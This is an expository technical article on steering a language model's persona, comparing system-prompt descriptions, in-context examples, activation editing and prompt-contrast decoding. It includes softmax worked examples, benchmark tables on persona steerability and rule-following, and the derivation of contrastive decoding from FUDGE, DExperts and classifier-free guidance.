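# Steering a language model's persona during decoding, compared with prompts, examples and activation editing

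## What a persona is for a language model, and where it can be set

A large language model is a program that continues text, and its persona is the character, role or personality trait that the text expresses. People assign personas to models in games and interactive fiction, in software that lets trainee teachers practise on simulated pupils, and in research that replaces survey respondents with a model. They usually do this by describing the persona in the model's input. Three other methods also leave the model's weights, the billions of numbers fixed by training, unchanged. These are adding sample exchanges to the input, editing the numbers the model computes as it produces each word, and changing the probabilities used to choose the next word. The last method is called decoding-time steering.

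A chat model already has the persona of a helpful, articulate assistant and tends to return to it, which is an obstacle for all four methods.

### From prompt to reply

The input to a chat model, the prompt, usually consists of a system prompt, which the operator writes, and a user's message, laid out as a dialogue with the assistant's turn still empty. Software cuts this text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token in its vocabulary the model then computes a logit, a raw score for how well that token would fit next. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

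$$p(v) = \frac{\exp(z_v/\tau)}{\sum_{u}\exp(z_u/\tau)}$$

Here $z_v$ is the logit of token $v$, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and $\tau$ is the temperature, which is 1 by default. The software picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again, until the model produces a token that marks the end. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the prompt and the tokens before it.

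In *Steer Model beyond Assistant*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model playing a six-year-old child who is asked for the melting point of iron and replies, "It's 1,538 degrees Celsius". Suppose that only three tokens can follow "It's", namely "1", "really" and "hot", with invented logits of 5, 3 and 2. Softmax gives them probabilities of 84%, 11% and 4%. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the child would answer with the number every time. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so about one reply in nine would begin "It's really". A higher temperature flattens the distribution, and at a temperature of 2 the probabilities become 63%, 23% and 14%. As the temperature approaches 0, sampling turns into greedy decoding.

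A persona can be present in a model's token probabilities and never show in greedy output, so the sampling temperature matters when reading results. Dong and colleagues ran their experiments at temperature 0, whereas Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, sampled their persona replies at temperature 1.

Between the tokens and the logits lies a stack of layers, 64 of them in Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and 80 in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Each token enters the stack as a vector, a long list of numbers, and each layer adds something to that vector. The running total is the residual stream. Leaving out a normalisation step, Izawa and colleagues write the work of one layer as

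$$h' = h + \mathrm{MHA}(h), \qquad h_{\text{next}} = h' + \mathrm{MLP}(h')$$

In multi-head attention (MHA), several attention heads work in parallel. Each head carries information from earlier tokens to the current position, and their outputs add up. The heads let the words "six-year-old" in a system prompt affect a token hundreds of positions later. The multi-layer perceptron (MLP) processes each position separately. Each of its neurons computes one number from the incoming vector, and that number determines how much of the neuron's contribution goes into the stream. All these intermediate numbers are called activations. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the vector at the last position into the logits.

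### Characters, roles and traits

Personas vary widely in scope, and the broadest is a full character profile. *Too Good to be Bad* (Yi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes Jean Valjean to a model with a short biography, seven adjectives and the scene in which he has to speak. *Enhancing Persona Following at Decoding Time via Dynamic Importance Estimation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) treats such a profile as a set of separate attributes, because a character's job may matter a great deal in one scene and hardly at all in the next.

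A social role, such as a teacher, an economist or a woman born in the 1990s who lives in Beijing, is much less detailed. *The Oscars of AI Theater* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of role-playing with language models, uses background detail to distinguish a coarse persona, defined by attributes such as gender and location, from a character with the relationships, scenes and states of mind of one particular figure. *Towards Stable and Personalised Profiles for Lexical Alignment in Spoken Human-Agent Dialogue* (2025) illustrates the same distinction with a teacher and Harry Potter, and points out that the teacher persona relies on stereotype. The prompt supplies one word, and the model fills in the rest from what its training texts associate with teachers.

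A personality trait is a single disposition, such as sycophancy or humour, that any character or role can have. Many studies take their traits from the Big Five, psychology's standard five-dimension description of personality: openness (creative, curious), conscientiousness (dutiful, disciplined, reliable), extraversion (outgoing, energetic), agreeableness (friendly, kind) and neuroticism (anxious, impatient). *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal* (2026) also uses these dimensions to classify larger personas, grading twenty short biographies as high, moderate or low on each. Liu and colleagues test traits with PersonalityBench, a set of 180,000 open questions, each probing one of the five dimensions. Traits are far easier to score than characters, which is one reason so many numerical comparisons of steering methods concern traits.

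### The assistant default

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) give a simple account of where the built-in persona comes from in *The Persona Selection Model*. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next token of books, articles, code and forum threads. Predicting a story or an argument well requires some representation of the people in it, so the resulting base model can continue text in the manner of many characters. In post-training, developers have the model complete the assistant's turn in dialogues and adjust its weights until those turns look the way they want. Marks et al. think this mostly refines one of the existing characters, the Assistant, but they say they are unsure how much of a chat model's behaviour this explains.

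In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) found a counterpart of this character in the activations. They prompted three open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download) to play 275 roles, averaged the activations for each role, and looked for the direction along which the roles differed most. In all three models, that direction had roles such as bard and ghost at one end and evaluator, reviewer and consultant at the other. The unprompted model was almost at the consultant end. In two of the three models, the roles least like the unprompted model included the fool, the zealot and the narcissist.

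A model can take on a role close to its default persona without ceasing to be the Assistant. When Lu and colleagues told Qwen 3 32B that it was a debugger and asked for its name, it answered that it was Qwen, a large-scale language model. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of the internal features of Google's small Gemma-3-4B, also reports that the Assistant can return while the model is playing another persona.

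According to Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a shorter companion to the post by Marks and colleagues, post-training promotes replies in which the Assistant is knowledgeable and helpful, and suppresses ineffective or harmful ones. A model should therefore be hardest to steer from its default persona towards ones that are ignorant, unhelpful or unpleasant, and experiments support this for each.

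There is more evidence about ignorance than about other traits. Dong and colleagues gave models grade-school mathematics problems and told them to answer either as a strong student or as a weak one. Qwen-2.5-14B (14 billion weights, or parameters) solved 92.5% as the strong student and 91% as the weak one, but Olmo-3.1-32B dropped from 89% to 19%. Qwen-2.5-32B, which is the same size as the Olmo model, barely changed, so size alone cannot explain the difference. Differences in training seem the most likely explanation.

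Newer commercial models still have this problem. Balog and Bakken (2026), in *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, compared models with 2,359 Norwegian pupils on a reading test. The pupils answered 69% of the questions correctly, while GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3.7-Flash, prompted to answer as a typical fifth-grader who may make mistakes, got 97% and 98.5%. Within the model families tested, the more capable model was usually less childlike. Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska (2026), in *Too Smart for Its Own Good?*, found the opposite trend. When they replayed moments at which a simulated pupil had shown too much knowledge, more capable models generally repeated the lapse less often. Their prompts specified which procedures the pupil had mastered and which misconceptions she held, whereas Balog and Bakken's gave an age and a grade. The results may differ because stronger models are better at following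 a precise account of what someone does not know.

Even a precise persona description can fail in ways that direct questions don't reveal. In *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) told GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.5 models that their persona had never heard of a certain product or organisation. When asked directly, the models never claimed in persona to know it. Yet they rated real items with a good record about 0.3 points higher on a seven-point scale than invented ones with similar names (psyllium husk against "Psyllyer humb"). Some of that gap may come from the sound of the invented names, which the researchers could match only imperfectly.

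Part of this difficulty exists before post-training, because the knowledge is already in the weights. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) reports that base models also struggle to "unknow" facts, but do reproduce many typical human errors, though less often than people do.

Models' difficulty in being unhelpful looks more like a pure product of post-training. Dong and colleagues restricted models to one subject, such as medicine, and asked them about others. With an ordinary system prompt, the five models refused between 18% and 66% of the off-topic questions. Chen and colleagues had predicted in their survey that a model playing the user's enemy would play the role worse as it became more helpful.

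Yi and colleagues tested how well leading models portrayed 800 fictional characters, 200 at each of four moral levels. Each score started at 5 and fell with every inconsistency a judge found. Moral paragons averaged 3.21, flawed but good characters 3.14, egoists 2.71 and villains 2.62. Most of the drop came between the flawed but good characters and the egoists, who are not truly malicious, and the traits that models portrayed worst included "manipulative" and "deceitful". These scores alone do not prove that safety training is responsible, because villains are also complicated parts. But *PERSONA* (2026), which uses activation editing rather than acting instructions, also reports that safety training makes some traits hard to change, and three judge models from different companies agreed on which ones.

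### Four points of intervention

Take the six-year-old and the melting point of iron once more. The operator can intervene at four points before "1,538" appears on the screen.

The first place she can set the persona is the description. She rewrites the system prompt to say that the child is six, has never had a science lesson and guesses when she does not know the answer. Every activation and logit after that depends on the new words. This method works with any service that accepts a system prompt.

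The second point is in the same input, where the operator adds in-context examples. For instance, the operator can include a few exchanges in which a child answers comparable questions, and the model continues the pattern. Examples can establish a whole persona. Marks and colleagues recall that researchers in 2021 turned a base model into a rudimentary assistant by placing fourteen sample conversations before the user's request. Examples require no more access than a description, but they take up more room in the prompt.

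The third place to set a persona is in the activations. While the model processes the text, the operator's code adds a steering vector (a direction associated with childishness, say) to the residual stream, or changes the output of selected attention heads or neurons. The operator must have the weights on a machine she controls and be able to insert code between the layers.

The last point at which a persona can be set is after the model computes the logits and before a token is chosen. In the invented example, adding 3 to the logit of "really" raises its probability from 11% to 72%. This leaves the activations at that step unchanged, but the chosen token becomes part of the input to the next step, so one early change can redirect the rest of the sentence. One way to decide which logits to raise, and by how much, is to run the model under two prompts and amplify the difference between their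 logits. The operator doesn't need access to the layers but does need the logits at every step, which is why Dong and colleagues used open-weight models. Most of the evidence on the third and fourth points comes from such models, typically with 3 to 32 billion parameters.

Fine-tuning, the main alternative, changes the weights. It requires example data and a training run for each new persona, and it can damage the model's existing abilities. The four interventions last only for one reply, so the same weights can give the next user a different persona. The distinction is not always sharp in practice, because some interventions also require training. *Persona Dosing* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the language model frozen but trains a small additional network on 1,250 examples to edit the model's activations.

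### Fidelity, fluency and compute

Whether an intervention is worth using depends on three quantities. The first is fidelity, which is how closely the reply matches the requested persona. For characters, Yi and colleagues define it as the consistency of actions, speech and inner thoughts with the prescribed traits. For a simulated population, the spread of behaviour has to be right as well as the average. On Balog and Bakken's measure of distance between score distributions, random guessing came closer to the Norwegian pupils than any prompted model did, and making a model fail at everything is not enough to simulate a child.

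Fluency is whether the text remains intelligible. It needs its own measurement because steering strongly enough in any direction produces gibberish, and gibberish with the right keywords may still look like the persona.

For traits, the common practice is to have a second language model grade each reply twice on a scale from 0 to 100. The trait score rates how strongly the reply expresses the trait, and the coherence score rates how intelligible it is. If $u$ is the setting of some steering method, $q$ a test question and $y$ the reply, Jin and colleagues define the two averages as

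$$s(u) = \mathbb{E}[J_{\text{trait}}(q,y)], \qquad a(u) = \mathbb{E}[J_{\text{coh}}(q,y)]$$

where $J$ is the judge's score. They then compare methods by the highest $s(u)$ that each can reach while $a(u)$ stays at 75 or above. The floor changes the picture considerably. With an ordinary steering vector, Qwen3-8B reached 89.9 for sycophancy under this rule and only 3.3 for evil.

The scores depend on the wording of the judge's instructions. Izawa and colleagues describe coherence as clarity without confusion or hallucination (invented facts). Taken literally, this description should penalise a persona whose trait is to invent facts. But in Jin and colleagues' tests, such a persona scored 98.7 on Qwen3-8B without falling below the coherence floor, so the judge seems to apply that part of the rubric leniently.

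Compute is the calculation needed for each reply, plus any preparation the method requires. A longer prompt adds tokens to process, while adding a ready-made vector takes almost no extra calculation. Dong and colleagues estimate that running the model under two prompts at every step roughly doubles the calculation.

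## Writing the persona into the prompt with descriptions and examples

A persona prompt needs no special access and takes little effort to try, so it is the baseline that every other method must beat. Researchers can easily make that baseline too weak. For example, a steering method may outperform the prompt "You are a child" only because the prompt doesn't describe the child in enough detail.

### One trait written three ways

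Suppose an operator wants a quarrelsome character, someone low in agreeableness and far from the assistant default. The shortest prompt uses one adjective:

> You are a quarrelsome person.

A detailed description tells the model what such a person does:

> You take offence quickly and never let a subject drop. When someone gives an opinion, you attack its weakest point first. You answer questions, but you grumble as you do. You never apologise, and you never soften a criticism with a compliment. If somebody proves you wrong, you pick a new quarrel. You are gruff with people in distress, but you don't mock them.

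In-context examples show the trait without stating a rule. For instance, the operator might write three exchanges. When the user asks whether to drive or take the train to the airport, the character replies, "The train, obviously. Did you even look at the traffic?" When the user asks for a novel to read, the character replies, "You haven't named one book you like. What am I supposed to do with that?" When the user mentions having just finished a marathon, the character replies, "In what time? People always leave that out."

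An adjective leaves most of the character up to the model, which can be enough when the trait is compatible with the assistant's default persona. *DIAL* (2026), a paper on adjusting how closely models follow instructions, gives an example in which Gemma-2-9B had to be humorous about car maintenance. Its reply began "Alrighty, buckle up buttercup", and the judge gave it a trait score of 94 and a coherence score of 85.

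One-line personas also change behavior that the operator never mentioned. In *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024) gave seven models 162 personas in the form "You are a lawyer", and used 30 wordings of "helpful assistant" to control for the effect of paraphrasing. Accuracy on factual and reasoning questions varied more across the personas than across the paraphrases. The gap between the best and worst personas averaged 21 percentage points for GPT-3.5 and under 5 for GPT-4. Accuracy on academic questions rose with the persona's level of education, although the prompts contained no instructions about making mistakes.

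The examples convey rhythm and tone, which are hard to describe, but the model has to infer what they have in common, which could be hostility, brevity or a habit of answering with a question. The description removes some of this guesswork by specifying where the trait applies.

It can be useful to build a persona description in steps, from a single adjective to a paragraph. *The Artificial Personality Model* (2026) describes a 2022 method by Jiang and colleagues that starts with "you are extroverted", adds keywords such as "talkative" and "energetic", and then has the model expand the keywords into a short portrait. *Scaling Personality Control in LLMs with Big Five Scaler Prompts* (2025) uses Jiang's prompts as baselines, along with a neutral prompt that mentions no personality. The neutral prompt is needed to tell how high the model would score on a trait without being given a personality.

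### How the words reach the reply

An attention head at position $i$ gives each earlier token $j$ a weight and adds up what those tokens have to offer:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m\le i}\exp(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad o_i=\sum_{j\le i} a_{ij}\,v_j$$

The head computes the query $q_i$ from the vector of token $i$, and the key $k_j$ and value $v_j$ from the vector of token $j$, and $d$ is the length of a query or key. The weights sum to 1, so the persona's tokens share a fixed total of attention with the rest of the context. If a head spread its attention evenly, a six-token persona line would get 6% of it in a text of 100 tokens and 0.6% in a text of 1,000. Real heads are much more selective, but other tokens can still reduce the persona's share.

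*A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026) gives direct evidence that attention to the system prompt matters. With the system prompt "answer only in French", the tiny Qwen2.5-0.5B stayed in French from start to finish in 31% of its 2,048-token samples. Increasing attention to the system prompt raised that to 94%. But Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) saw little improvement from a similar reweighting on tests with more realistic system prompts. Too little attention may explain why a very small model stops following a simple rule, but it doesn't explain every failure.

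Examples also influence the reply through attention heads that match the current position in the text to a similar earlier one and make whatever came next there more likely. When the model is about to start a reply, the closest match is the start of an earlier reply, so examples strongly affect opening words and format.

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) treats the number of examples as a matter of accumulating evidence. In a simplified version with only two hypotheses, the persona and the default, and with independent examples $x_1,\dots,x_n$, Bayes' rule gives

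$$\frac{p(\text{persona}\mid x_1,\dots,x_n)}{p(\text{default}\mid x_1,\dots,x_n)} = \frac{p(\text{persona})}{p(\text{default})}\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{p(x_i\mid \text{persona})}{p(x_i\mid \text{default})}$$

If the persona starts at hypothetical odds of 1 to 1,000 and every example triples them, its probability is 7% after four examples, 42% after six and 87% after eight. The paper therefore predicts a sudden learning curve, where the first few examples seem to do nothing. If the default assistant would have given the same reply, the ratio is 1 and the example doesn't change the odds.

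### When examples do worse than a description

The three quarrelsome replies above are all very short, and the model may copy their length along with their temper. If a user asks how a mortgage works, it may produce one rude line when the operator wanted a surly but complete explanation. It may also reuse "obviously" in every other answer.

Mu and colleagues measured how strong this pull can be by giving models a system prompt for one job and then adding 5, 10 or 20 demonstrations of an unrelated task, such as translation, to the conversation. Across 504 such cases, GPT-4o followed its system prompt 55% of the time and o3-mini 82%. In follow-up tests on a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, demonstrations generally distracted the model more as separate dialogue turns than as a single message, and the distraction grew as more turns were added. Unlike persona examples, these demonstrations were meant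 to mislead, but accidental features of a persona example can exert the same pull.

A few example exchanges also cover only a small part of a detailed character. Jun, Choi and colleagues wrote 211 character profiles of about 590 words each for *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents* (2026), and counted nearly 150 separate facts in an average profile. If one exchange reveals five facts, six exchanges reveal at most 30, or about a fifth of the profile, and the model has to guess the rest.

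Recent experiments test the number, selection and content of examples separately. *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (2026) compares a one-line persona with six demonstrations, in tasks such as choosing between lotteries or deciding whether to accept someone's split of a sum of money. In one series, the demonstrations include written reasoning, and the share that shows the target disposition (risk-seeking, for example) is 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%. The 0% condition isolates the effect of the examples' format, because none of them show the trait.

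For one creativity task, improving a stapler, the researchers left out the demonstrations because they found no public collection of product ideas with human ratings. An operator without such a source has to invent the examples and adds her own stereotypes to them.

*Open-Source Large Language Models as Multilingual Crowdworkers* (2025) varied the number of sample personas between 0 and 10 and drew them at random three times, to see how the samples affected the similarity of the output. Its models wrote short persona profiles and did not act them out, but the same design can be used to test prompts that ask a model to act out a persona. If a researcher tries only one set of examples, a poor result could come from the number of examples or from the particular ones drawn.

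### What to put in a long description

A profile's layout seems to matter little if its content is good. Jun and colleagues tested each of their profiles as a structured form and as continuous prose on five open-weight models. The two versions' scores differed by less than 0.1 on PersonaGym, an interview test where most scores were between 4.3 and 4.8. On a test of longer scenes, prose helped some models and hurt others. Invented characters did about as well as figures from well-known films and series. The researchers warn that these results apply to rich profiles and may not hold for sparse ones.

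Jun and colleagues also cite earlier work in which guidelines for behaviour worked better than descriptive sketches. This suggests using "you go for its weakest point first" rather than "you have a combative nature". *Memory-Driven Role-Playing* (2026) pairs a structured memory of the character with directions on which parts to use for a given cue, and compares this with a plain narrative and a short persona card. The structured version differs from the others in both layout and directions, so if it scored better, we would not know which of the two had helped.

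### How far a few statements move a model

Miehling, Desmond and colleagues (2024) introduced the Prompt-Steering benchmark in *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models*. It measures how far persona prompts can shift a model along 32 dimensions, among them agreeableness, political liberalism and the belief that the end justifies the means. For each dimension they had short statements for and against. They placed $k$ of them in the system prompt under the words "You abide by the following principles", then asked the model to answer yes or no to whether it would say another statement from the same dimension. From many such answers they estimated a distribution $p$, between 0 and 1, of how likely the model was to answer in line with the trait.

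Their index for steering towards the trait is

$$\gamma_k^+ = \frac{W(p,\hat p^+) - W(p_k^+,\hat p^+)}{W(\hat p^+,\hat p^-)}$$

Here $p$ is the unsteered model's distribution, and $p_k^+$ is the model's distribution when given $k$ statements in favour of the trait. The extremes $\hat p^+$ and $\hat p^-$ are the distributions that would result if every answer favoured or rejected the trait, respectively. $W$ is the Wasserstein distance, the average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. The index $\gamma_k^-$ is defined in the same way for the opposite direction.

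The index is easier to understand if each distribution is reduced to its average, on a scale from 0 to 1. If a model starts at 0.7, rises to 0.9 with statements in favour and drops to 0.2 with statements against, then $\gamma^+$ is 0.2 and $\gamma^-$ is 0.5. No prompt could have pushed $\gamma^+$ above 0.3, because the scale ends at 1. The sum of $\gamma^+$ and $\gamma^-$ is 0.7, which is the distance between the two steered positions and doesn't depend on the starting point.

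With one statement, Llama 3 8B moved an average of 0.22 towards the traits when steered towards them and 0.56 away when steered away. IBM's Granite 7B moved only 0.05 and 0.16. Some of the difference between directions probably reflects where the models started. Moving away from psychopathy is an improvement, so the difference does not mean that models are easier to make unpleasant. More statements usually had more effect, but Phi-3-medium sometimes moved back as the list grew. Miehling and colleagues suspect that this is a defence against jailbreaks, some of which also fill the prompt with examples.

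Dong and colleagues later ran the benchmark on five open-weight models and reported the sum of the two indices:

| Model | One statement | Five statements |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 0.69 | 0.92 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 0.76 | 0.91 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.76 | 0.91 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 0.82 | 0.93 |

Adding four sentences to the prompt raised Qwen-2.5-7B's score by 0.25, whereas contrast decoding with a single statement raised it by 0.13. At least for this model, expanding the prompt was the better first step.

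Scores above 0.9 leave little to improve, but a yes-or-no answer is an easy test. Miehling and colleagues also checked some free-form replies. When they asked Llama 3 8B whether it often started arguments, it explained that it was a digital assistant without opinions. Given one principle about ignoring other people's needs, it answered, "Yeah! I love to stir the pot". A model can also keep a role while admitting that it is a language model. Lu and colleagues prompted Llama 3.3 70B to be an engineer and asked whether it was a language model. It replied that it was, "but I'm also an engineer".

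A single sentence can get a model to say that it loves arguments, but prompts work less evenly when the model has to sustain a persona. In *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models* (2026), prompts for openness and neuroticism clearly raised those traits in dialogue. Prompts for conscientiousness and agreeableness did less, probably because chat models already have those traits and there is less room to raise them. That can't explain the trouble models have with immoral characters, which even a 600-word description may not get them to play convincingly. Jun and colleagues found that immoral characters scored lower than moral ones on all five models. When the researchers rewrote moral profiles to make the same characters immoral, Qwen3-235B's PersonaGym score fell by 0.82 points, and the opposite rewrite raised it by 0.26.

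### Prompts with many rules

A long persona prompt tends to become a list of rules that can conflict. Mu and colleagues describe a prompt with seven rules for Carlos, a duck in Baltimore harbour. Carlos may only quack and waddle, must not use human language, and has a secret that he reveals only when the user says an exact phrase. The published system prompts they collected averaged 5.1 rules that a reader could mark as kept or broken.

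A stress test from early 2025 used the system prompt of an adventure game with between 1 and 20 added rules of the form "if this happens, output that text". Simple programs checked the replies. The scores of GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek V3 and DeepSeek R1 all fell towards zero as the number of rules grew. The reasoning model o3-mini scored higher, but its score also declined.

Newer models do far better on some versions of this test but still fail others. In *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025), each instruction requires the model to include a certain word in a business report. The best of the 20 models tested included 68% of the words when 500 were required. The monitoring company Arize reran the benchmark in May 2026 and reported in *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* that GPT-5.5 included 99% of the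 words when up to 5,000 were required, apart from one dip.

Yet the same GPT-5.5 did much worse in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026), which tested models on up to 12 rules at a time, drawn from 36 kinds such as exact paragraph counts and forbidden letters. With seven rules, GPT-5.5 followed all of them in fewer than half of its replies. Claude 4.7 Opus fell below half at six rules, and 12 of the 15 models did so at three or fewer.

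The two results differ partly in what they count. A report that includes 99% of 5,000 required words still breaks 50 rules, so it would score zero if it had to keep them all. If failures are independent, the chance of keeping every rule is the product of the chances of keeping each one, so a model that keeps each of seven rules 90% of the time keeps all seven 48% of the time. Vasileva found that failures were nearly independent.

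The kind of rule matters as well. In her test, each added rule reduced compliance with rules about structure, which the model has to track throughout the reply, twice as much as compliance with rules about words. Adding rules to a persona prompt should therefore reduce compliance with "Never say sorry" less than with "keep every sentence under eight words".

Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, used mostly rules about required and forbidden words, with a few about length and structure. The share of replies that kept every rule fell as follows:

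| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 94% | 75% | 24% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 92% | 83% | 31% | 2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85% | 59% | 12% | 0% |
| Qwen 35B | 73% | 45% | 10% | 0% |
| Qwen 27B | 59% | 35% | 9% | 1% |

Following twenty simple rules at once is thus no longer hopeless, although Mu tested conditional rules, so the numbers are not directly comparable. A persona also differs from all these tests because the harm from a broken rule depends on which rule it is. A character may still be recognisable after breaking one rule out of twenty, but Carlos ruins the game if he speaks English even once.

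### Building and testing the baseline

The following procedure gives prompting a fair chance before the operator turns to anything else.

1. Write a neutral prompt and a one-adjective prompt, and score both. Add a few paraphrases of the neutral prompt to see how much the score moves through wording alone.
2. Write a description of behaviour. Include what the character does under pressure, what she doesn't know and where the trait stops. Keep the rules that must never fail to about five, and look for pairs that conflict, such as "be curt" and "explain thoroughly". Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025), in *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale*, found that such tension is an important reason why models do worse as instructions accumulate.
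3. Try the important rules in different places. In *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026), Llama and Qwen3 models favoured rules near the start of a list, while Claude and Gemini models favoured those near the end. Eliav found that moving the rules from the system prompt to the user's message helped two models and hurt two. Repeating them at the end is worth a try, since Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, cites a dialogue test in which this raised compliance by 22 points.
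4. Keep the description and add examples to it. Vary their topics, lengths and opening words. Compare none, two, four and eight, with several random draws of each, and include a set that has the same format but lacks the trait.
5. Score the prompts on questions that played no part in writing them, with several sampled replies to each. Let a program check whatever it can. Kutomanov reports a case with ten instructions in which a judge model passed 66% of the replies and a program only 21%.

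Prompting has probably reached its limit when new statements and examples no longer raise the trait score on fresh questions, or when each repair breaks something else. If the quarrelsome character keeps apologising and the child still knows the melting point of iron, the model's default assistant persona is overriding the prompt, and a longer description is unlikely to change that. Asking for another attempt helps only a little. In Vasileva's tests, choosing the best of five replies or having the model correct itself led it to follow one or two more rules, and having it plan beforehand made no difference.

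A last check is to sample twenty replies to the same question at temperature 1. If none is in character, the description is missing something or the model cannot play the part. If three or four are, the model can already produce the persona from this prompt but usually doesn't, and a method that changes the token probabilities could make such replies more common.

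## Amplifying a persona prompt by contrasting it with a default prompt

A persona prompt that works in only three replies out of twenty has shifted the token probabilities in the right direction, but not far enough. Prompt-contrast decoding amplifies this shift. For each token, it runs the model once with the persona prompt and once with a default prompt such as "You are a helpful assistant". It subtracts the default logits from the persona logits to isolate the persona prompt's contribution, then adds a multiple of that difference to the persona logits. Dong and colleagues call this multiple "system prompt strength".

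### Two passes for every token

Producing one token takes four steps.

1. Prepare two inputs with the same user message. One has the persona prompt as its system prompt, and the other has the default prompt.
2. Run the model on both, which gives every token in the vocabulary a persona logit and a default logit.
3. Combine the two sets of logits with the formula below, where α is the contrast strength.
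4. Choose a token from the result, append it to both inputs and start again.

$$p_\alpha = \mathrm{softmax}\big(z_{\text{persona}} + \alpha\,(z_{\text{persona}} - z_{\text{default}})\big)$$

Setting α to 0 gives ordinary prompting, and setting it to −1 removes the persona altogether. The same formula in terms of probabilities is

$$p_\alpha(v) \propto p_{\text{persona}}(v)\left(\frac{p_{\text{persona}}(v)}{p_{\text{default}}(v)}\right)^{\alpha}$$

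A token's score therefore rises if the token is more probable under the persona prompt than under the default prompt, and falls if it is less probable.

The method adds each chosen token to both inputs, which partly limits the steering. Once a reply begins "Um, I dunno", the natural continuation is childish under either prompt, so the two sets of logits move closer together and there is less difference to amplify. Most of the steering should therefore happen in the opening words and at later points where the assistant's default manner could return.

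### When a near-impossible token wins

Suppose the six-year-old is asked for the melting point of iron and only four tokens can start the reply. The logits are invented.

| First token | Persona logit | Default logit | Difference | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iron | 3 | 5 | −2 | 66.5% | 9.6% | 0.1% |
| Um | 2 | 1 | 1 | 24.5% | 71.1% | 11.8% |
| I | 1 | 1 | 0 | 9.0% | 9.6% | 0.6% |
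| teddy | −4 | −9 | 5 | 0.06% | 9.6% | 87.5% |

With ordinary prompting, the child usually starts an encyclopaedic sentence about iron. At α = 1 she usually hesitates, as the operator wanted. At α = 2 she says "teddy", a word that had a probability of only 6 in 10,000 under the persona prompt. Its probability under the default prompt was far lower still, and the formula favours words with a high ratio between the two. Training does little to make such tiny probabilities accurate, so the large ratio may be mostly noise.

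With greedy decoding, the output changes in jumps as α increases. "Iron" has the highest score until α reaches one third, "Um" from there to 1.5, and "teddy" above that. A small increase in α may therefore leave the reply to one question unchanged but ruin the reply to another.

### Where the formula comes from

Earlier methods for steering text during decoding also restricted which tokens could win. Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, started from Bayes' rule. If $x$ is the text so far and $a$ is a desired attribute, such as formality, then

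$$p(v\mid x,a) \propto p(v\mid x)\,p(a\mid x,v)$$

The language model supplies the first factor. A small trained predictor supplies the second, which is the chance that the finished text will have the attribute if $v$ comes next. Yang and Klein applied the predictor only to the model's 200 most probable tokens, mainly to save computing time. They used GPT-2 Medium to complete couplets from Shakespeare's sonnets with a second line that had the right metre, rhymed with the first and ended a sentence. The steered model met all three conditions 44% of the time, and the unsteered model never did. But every new attribute needs its own predictor, and the ones for couplets were trained on 10 million generated texts.

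Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, replaced the predictor with two fine-tuned language models, an expert trained on desirable text and an anti-expert trained on undesirable text:

$$\tilde p = \mathrm{softmax}\big(z + \alpha\,(z^{+} - z^{-})\big)$$

Here $z$, $z^+$ and $z^-$ are the logits of the original model, the expert and the anti-expert. Before adding the difference, the method removes every token outside the original model's most probable ones. In a test on toxic language, with harmless openings and 25 continuations of each, GPT-2 Large produced at least one toxic continuation for 52% of the openings. Steering with α = 2 reduced this to 13%.

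They also tried using the original model as its own expert. With $z^+ = z$, the formula becomes $z + \alpha(z - z^-)$, which is the prompt-contrast formula with a fine-tuned anti-expert in place of the default prompt. This version produced toxic text for 19% of the openings and was less fluent and less varied than the version with a separate expert.

*Contrastive Decoding* (2022) needs no fine-tuning. It contrasts a large model with a small one and favours tokens with the highest ratio between the two probabilities. On its own, this rule would often choose words like "teddy", so the method first applies a plausibility threshold. *An Empirical Study On Contrastive Search And Contrastive Decoding* (2022) gives the threshold as a formula, which for a persona prompt becomes

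$$\mathcal V_{\text{keep}} = \{v : p_{\text{persona}}(v) \ge \beta \max_w p_{\text{persona}}(w)\}$$

Every token outside this set gets a probability of zero. The papers call the threshold α, but here it is β to distinguish it from the contrast strength. In the example, a β of 0.1 sets the cut-off at a tenth of 66.5%, or 6.65%, which keeps "I" and excludes "teddy". At α = 2, the child now says "Um" 95% of the time and "I" about 5%.

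The last step was to borrow classifier-free guidance from image generation. Sanchez, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance*, ran one language model with and without its prompt. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a given text came from prompt $c$ is proportional to $p(\text{text}\mid c)/p(\text{text})$. The model's two predictions can therefore replace FUDGE's predictor without any training.

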